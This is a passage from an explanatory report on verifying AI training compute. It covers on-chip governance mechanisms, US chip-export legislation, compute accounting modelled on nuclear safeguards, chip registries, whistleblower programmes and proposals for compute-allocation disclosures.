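Larger enclosures are easier to design but harder to maintain. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure in that year. Someone would then have to open the rack, unless the operator had installed spare chips in advance.

Attestation can show that a chip runs NVIDIA's official firmware, but an outsider who can't read the code doesn't know what that firmware does. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an open-source guarantee processor, and destructive inspection of randomly chosen chips to confirm that they match the published design. Another option is to give each accelerator three processors from different manufacturers and accept any answer that two of them agree on.

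Somebody also has to approve updates. On ordinary devices the manufacturer signs them, which leaves one company, and perhaps its government, in control of what the chip counts. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from a minimum number of parties. With five governments and a minimum of four, no single government could change the rules, but any two could block a change, including an urgent security fix. The scheme is technically easy, as the sample code fits on a page, but agreeing on the five governments would be much harder.

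### Time and cost

Chips already in use are the main reason for the long timelines. A manufacturer can't add circuits to a finished chip, so an integrated design becomes useful only as new chips replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1–4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7–3.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier training.

| Approach | Estimated time |
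|---|---|
| One retrofitted design, to develop and test (Scher and Thiergart) | Less than 2 years |
| Retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years |
| Built into new chips, until they displace old ones (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years |
| On-chip metering in general, including wide deployment (cited by Ansari) | 5.5–8 years |

The network card is the most promising part to retrofit. It carries a chip's traffic to the wider cluster, and companies can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that the large cloud companies have their own network hardware and would find the change costly.

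They estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10–100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 50–90 person-years, including up to 40 to design an open guarantee processor. The extra circuits may be a small part of the cost. In another design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks would track a chip's permitted usage and take up less than 1% of an H100.

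Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the ideas that need further research, and cited a review that found no working prototypes. If manufacturers began serious work on an integrated design now, it would displace older chips between 2030 and 2034, based on the estimate of 3.7–7.9 years.

### Privacy, control and trust in American chips

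Today's attestation already discloses something about the customer, since NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing allow it to collect the customer's IP address and information that uniquely identifies each GPU. FlexHEG was originally meant to work without authorities even needing to know who owned a chip. Petrie and colleagues gave this up for early versions, because occasional inspections require a register of owners and locations. Those versions can still protect the details of a training run, which developers most want to hide.

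They also accept that a worldwide system for controlling compute could invite serious abuse. They answer that several major states should have to approve every rule, and that a system that only verifies gives states no new power to coerce anyone. The second point is less convincing for surveillance, because although determined states can already monitor data centres, as Petrie and colleagues say, signed records would make it much easier.

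Verification can already depend on the manufacturer. Intel runs a service that can check its own processors and NVIDIA's GPUs together, but it has to send the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's issues no confirmation. A regulator relying on a service like this couldn't verify a compute figure without the company that sold the chips. Verifiers can avoid this by keeping their own copy of the public keys, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party to an agreement publish a list of these keys so that others can compare the lists.

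NVIDIA's public objections concern control. In a blog post, it called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and said they would damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against chips that somebody can disable remotely, but a weaker one against a processor that only signs receipts. Some versions of FlexHEG are similar to remotely disabled chips, because the chip would stop working unless it received an approved update every few months. Even a processor that only signs receipts would have access to everything that enters and leaves the accelerator, so a flaw in it could expose a developer's model.

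Chip makers could lose exports because buyers may suspect a back door even where none exists. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the back door existed. Petrie and colleagues expect verification to help exports in some cases, since a government might allow sales to a country it doesn't fully trust if the chips could prove how their owner used them. This would probably work only if buyers could inspect the design themselves, and NVIDIA's accelerators are proprietary.

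### US chip-security legislation

Congress is close to requiring security mechanisms for exported AI chips through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, but the bill is meant to stop smuggling to China rather than to verify the work chips do. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them, within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

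Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. A company attestation here is a statement by a business, not signed by a chip. The strictest option is a signal from the chip itself. Ansari explains that trusted servers can send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

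In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA already has fleet-management software that can locate its chips, although Tom's Hardware notes that customers have to opt in.

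Chow (2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) says his was the last approval needed and the text could appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, the final wording wasn't public.

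The committee's version applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, and it doesn't require them to count operations. A developer that trained a model in Texas on chips bought in the United States would have no new obligation. If the Commerce Department chose signed location signals, manufacturers would have to protect the signing keys of exported chips from owners who might copy them, and a compute counter would need the same protection.

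## How would undeclared training runs be found?

Even perfect measurements of every declared run would not reveal an undeclared one. To rule out undeclared runs, a verifier has to find out how many chips exist, who controls them and how they were used. Small errors matter because 1% of a year's computing on a million chips is enough to train a model above California's threshold.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that a verifier must confirm both that known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. An operator who wanted to hide a training run would choose whichever violation is less likely to be detected. If a verifier had a 95% chance of detecting hidden work at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the overall chance of catching a careful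 operator would be about 30%.

### Accounting for chip time

For known sites, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which works like a time sheet:

remainder = (number of chips × hours in the period) − chip-hours explained by verified work

The chip-hours left after subtracting declared work contain idle time, errors and any undeclared work. Electricity meters on the servers can show how long the chips were active. Working out how many hours the declared work took is harder. An auditor who has confirmed the number of operations still has to divide it by the operations a chip performs in an hour, which depends on utilisation. Baker and colleagues would assume a high utilisation, so that the auditor never credits a run with more hours than it needed.

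An honest but inefficient developer can look much like one with a hidden second run if the verifier assumes too high an MFU. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The developer trains for 90% of that time at an MFU of 35% and correctly declares 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who assumes an MFU of 50% can explain only 4.5 million chip-hours. That leaves 2.7 million unexplained, or 37% of the site's time, although the chips were idle for only 10% of it. At an MFU of 50%, the unexplained hours would be enough for another 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

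To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on the best utilisation that similar runs have reached in practice, and might even help developers with low utilisation to improve it. If anyone built signed counters into the chips, the verifier could use their readings instead of the assumption. The verifier also has to account for work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other types of chips or developing a separate check for it.

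### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have kept this kind of account for decades. For each period, a plant that handles plutonium calculates its "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With perfect instruments and no losses, MUF would be zero. Real instruments have errors, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests whether MUF is larger than those errors could explain. It publishes target uncertainties for each measurement method, and combining the uncertainties of all the measurements gives σ, the standard uncertainty of the whole balance. If inspectors investigate every MUF above 1.645σ, they will get a false alarm at an honest plant in 5% of periods and have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.29σ.

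At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects σ to be about 1% of the amount processed. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, σ is 80 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 263 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting alone therefore can't protect a large plant, and inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and checks of the building's design during construction.

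An inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can measure the stock again, but only records remain of how a chip was used in a past hour. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should also average zero, whereas the remainder for compute is always positive because some chips are broken, idle between jobs or held in reserve. A verifier has to subtract an estimate of that idle time before testing whether the rest is significant.

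The amount of compute that matters also shrinks over time. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. An amount of unaccounted-for compute that was too small to train a dangerous model one year could therefore be enough two years later.

Compute is easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because chips are separate objects that an inspector can count exactly, while some of the plutonium at a processing plant is dissolved in liquids or stuck in pipes.

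### A million chips

A million H100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak perform about 1.25 × 10^28 operations a year. A 1% accounting error is 1.25 × 10^26 operations, more than California's threshold of 10^26. The same error is 88 million chip-hours, nearly three times what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

Under the IAEA's test, a 95% chance of detecting a hidden run of 10^26 operations, with false alarms in 5% of periods, would require a standard uncertainty of at most 0.24% of the fleet's yearly total. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be 0.024%. Even the best-documented developer in the earlier uncertainty budgets had a standard uncertainty of 2.4% for a single run.

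Verifiers can reduce the absolute error by closing the account more often or by keeping a separate account for each site. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout. It includes an error of 6% because a recent auditing proposal presents that figure as achievable.

| Chips in one account | Period | Total operations | 1% error | 6% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
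| 1,000,000 | 1 month | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

The smaller figures are partly misleading, because a training run can last many months and use several sites. Twelve monthly errors of 1.0 × 10^25 add up to about 1.25 × 10^26 if they all have the same cause, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is about 3.6 × 10^25. Similarly, the combined error for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each is 1.25 × 10^25 if the site errors are independent, but ten times that if every site uses the same faulty method. Frequent accounts still let the verifier notice a problem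 within weeks.

If the verifier measures compute in chip-hours, a chip could have done twice as many operations in an unexplained hour by using the FP8 number format instead of BF16. A cautious verifier would therefore have to double the figures in the error columns.

Fleets of this size already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 40% utilisation, this much hardware could perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would use about 1/1,900 of that capacity. The total is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through one supplier, Broadcom, reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter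 of 2026 alone.

### Counting chips and registering owners

An undeclared run of 10^26 operations needs about 8,000 H100s for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Public sales estimates are far too rough to show whether that many chips are missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* puts NVIDIA's H100 and H200 total for the last quarter of 2024 at 681,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 580,000 to 797,000. The upper bound is 116,000 chips above the estimate, enough for 14 year-long runs of that size. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, the range is 6,250 to 25,000 chips a quarter, and Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei ranges too literally.

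A registry of AI chips could start from manufacturers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe one in which owners tell a regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, and developers are getting better at training one model across several of them. The main gap in such a registry would be the millions of chips that companies bought before it existed.

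Baker and colleagues suggest checking a chip registry by tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Even small samples can work well. If 8,000 of a million registered chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see about 370 chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 800 are missing, enough for a year-long run of 10^25 operations, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,700. Owners would need good records of broken and replaced chips, or inspectors couldn't tell legitimate losses from diversions. Sampling also can't reveal chips that were never registered.

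The table gives the two surveys' assessments of the main options.

| Option | Assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High feasibility, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Registry of data centres | High feasibility, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that prove their location with timed signals | High feasibility, 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
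| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| National intelligence | Well established, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Satellite images, site inspections, public information | Useful only as supplements | Baker and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart's "high" rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle, and they report low confidence in most of their ratings. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Without it, a registry could take much longer than a year. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the concentration of compute in a few companies as an advantage for verification, but also calls compute contested because some countries restrict exports of the hardware. A country subject to such restrictions may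 not want to hand over a list of its chips.

### Identifying customers and mapping clusters

A registry of chip owners doesn't show who used the chips, because many developers rent them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require cloud providers to identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Providers could record each customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and the purpose of the work. A regulator could consult these records when it suspects that somebody has released an unreported model, or require providers to report certain cases. The regulator would have to add up each customer's use across providers.

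President Biden's revoked executive order included a basic version of this rule for foreign customers. It also required companies to report the location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, the BF16 peak of about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below that limit could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A rule meant to find every place where such a run could happen therefore needs a much lower limit.

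Lower limits quickly become hard to enforce. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in the institute's draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, although MIRI admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. It calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations at 100% of their BF16 peak or 50% of their FP8 peak. At 40% of the BF16 peak, the run would take five years.

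Erben and colleagues would map AI compute by combining reports from cluster owners with public announcements and mandatory disclosure of large chip sales. They consider this manageable because few companies have enough chips for a run above the EU's threshold. But the well-known developers probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, so a map that covers only them would leave out most of it.

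The EU's task is narrower than a treaty body's because it only needs to find models that companies have placed on its market. Erben and colleagues note that a regulator could spot-check those models by estimating their compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are rough, so they could justify questioning the developer but not much more. They also would not help find a model that its developer keeps secret.

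### Hidden sites and the people who know about them

A large hidden site still needs electricity. Including servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s draw about 45 MW, and a data centre of that size often has its own substation. A run of 10^25 operations spread over a year needs only 800 chips and about 1.1 MW. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 MW as a possible limit for registering data centres, and estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of sites exceed it. Grid records could therefore produce a manageable list when searching for a 45 MW site, but not for a 1.1 MW site. Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centres may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips matter, but consider it less reliable than tracking chips.

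Satellite and infrared images can help choose which sites to inspect, but they don't prove what a building contains. Baker and colleagues treat both images and inspections as supplements because a determined state could probably avoid them. Erben and colleagues would use unilateral monitoring, such as satellite surveillance, only as a last resort against operators already under suspicion, because it is intrusive.

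Hiding a site also involves builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. In practice, decisions to report aren't independent, since a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Large teams may also become unnecessary as AI takes over more of the research and programming.

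Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme could protect the people who report. All relevant employees would regularly visit an office run by the verifier, for the same length of time, so that their employer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, each employee could privately check the company's declarations about their own work. Even an employee who knows nothing about a hidden run may notice that a declared run used fewer chips than the company claims. The verifier could also offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. In the EU, the AI Act already extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act.

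### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow the development of the most capable models, published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). It proposes that AI companies regularly report what share of their compute goes to research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to verify both that the compute they can see matches the report and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on the second check, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on chips the auditors don't know about.

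Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure. The company logs every piece of work with its chip-hours, type of chip and time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Additional details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, and any jobs or AI agents that the work started |
| Answering customers | Customer account, model, number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
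| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the work being monitored |

The company then converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Using AI and human reviewers, it classifies each piece of work by whether it could make models more capable. It also estimates idle time, including spare chips, stoppages and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, and idle chips 7%. Another 2% serves customers but also produces data the company later trains on. The remaining 8% goes to other research and to programs that check for misuse.

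Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish these shares every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate, the ratios used to convert between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "non-capabilities" research. Companies would at first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

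They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, since an error of six percentage points couldn't hide the slowdown in their example, in which the share of compute that improves capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

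With the same 6% error, an auditor could easily miss an entire undeclared run. For a million chips, 6% of two weeks' work is 2.9 × 10^25 operations, almost three times the EU's threshold, and 6% of a year's work is 7.5 times California's. The idle time in the example is even larger. The underlying logs would be more useful than the published percentages because they link each job to the jobs it started and to data later used in training. An auditor could use these links to add up all the work behind one model, including the work of generating text for it with another model.

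### Doubts about classification and secrecy

*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, predicts that regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about the work and most projects involve some of both. It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of research they count as safety work. A company would gain little by mislabelling capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read it. But the rule might stop safety researchers from using the company's newest methods, which would make their work less relevant.

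Dean and Larsen also concede that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't improve models much. An imprecise boundary may be enough for tracking a company's overall direction, but under a legal cap on capabilities research, every borderline project could be disputed. A compute threshold for single models avoids this problem because the regulator only has to decide which operations went into a model, whatever their purpose.

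Confidentiality is a problem under either approach, because the logs would contain code, datasets and records of customers' activity. Some customers have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their text, and Dean and Larsen would leave these customers' transcripts out of the logs. An auditor could then see the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not what the model was doing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping transcripts for only a few days, storing a small random sample or letting large customers hold their own copies. Cost is a smaller problem, since they estimate that storing a month of usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

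A sealed computer system could also read the logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an auditing environment that releases only a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on in advance. Both sides would rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring of the equipment to trust the result. Such a system could protect a company's secrets, but someone would still have to decide in advance how it should classify each kind of work.
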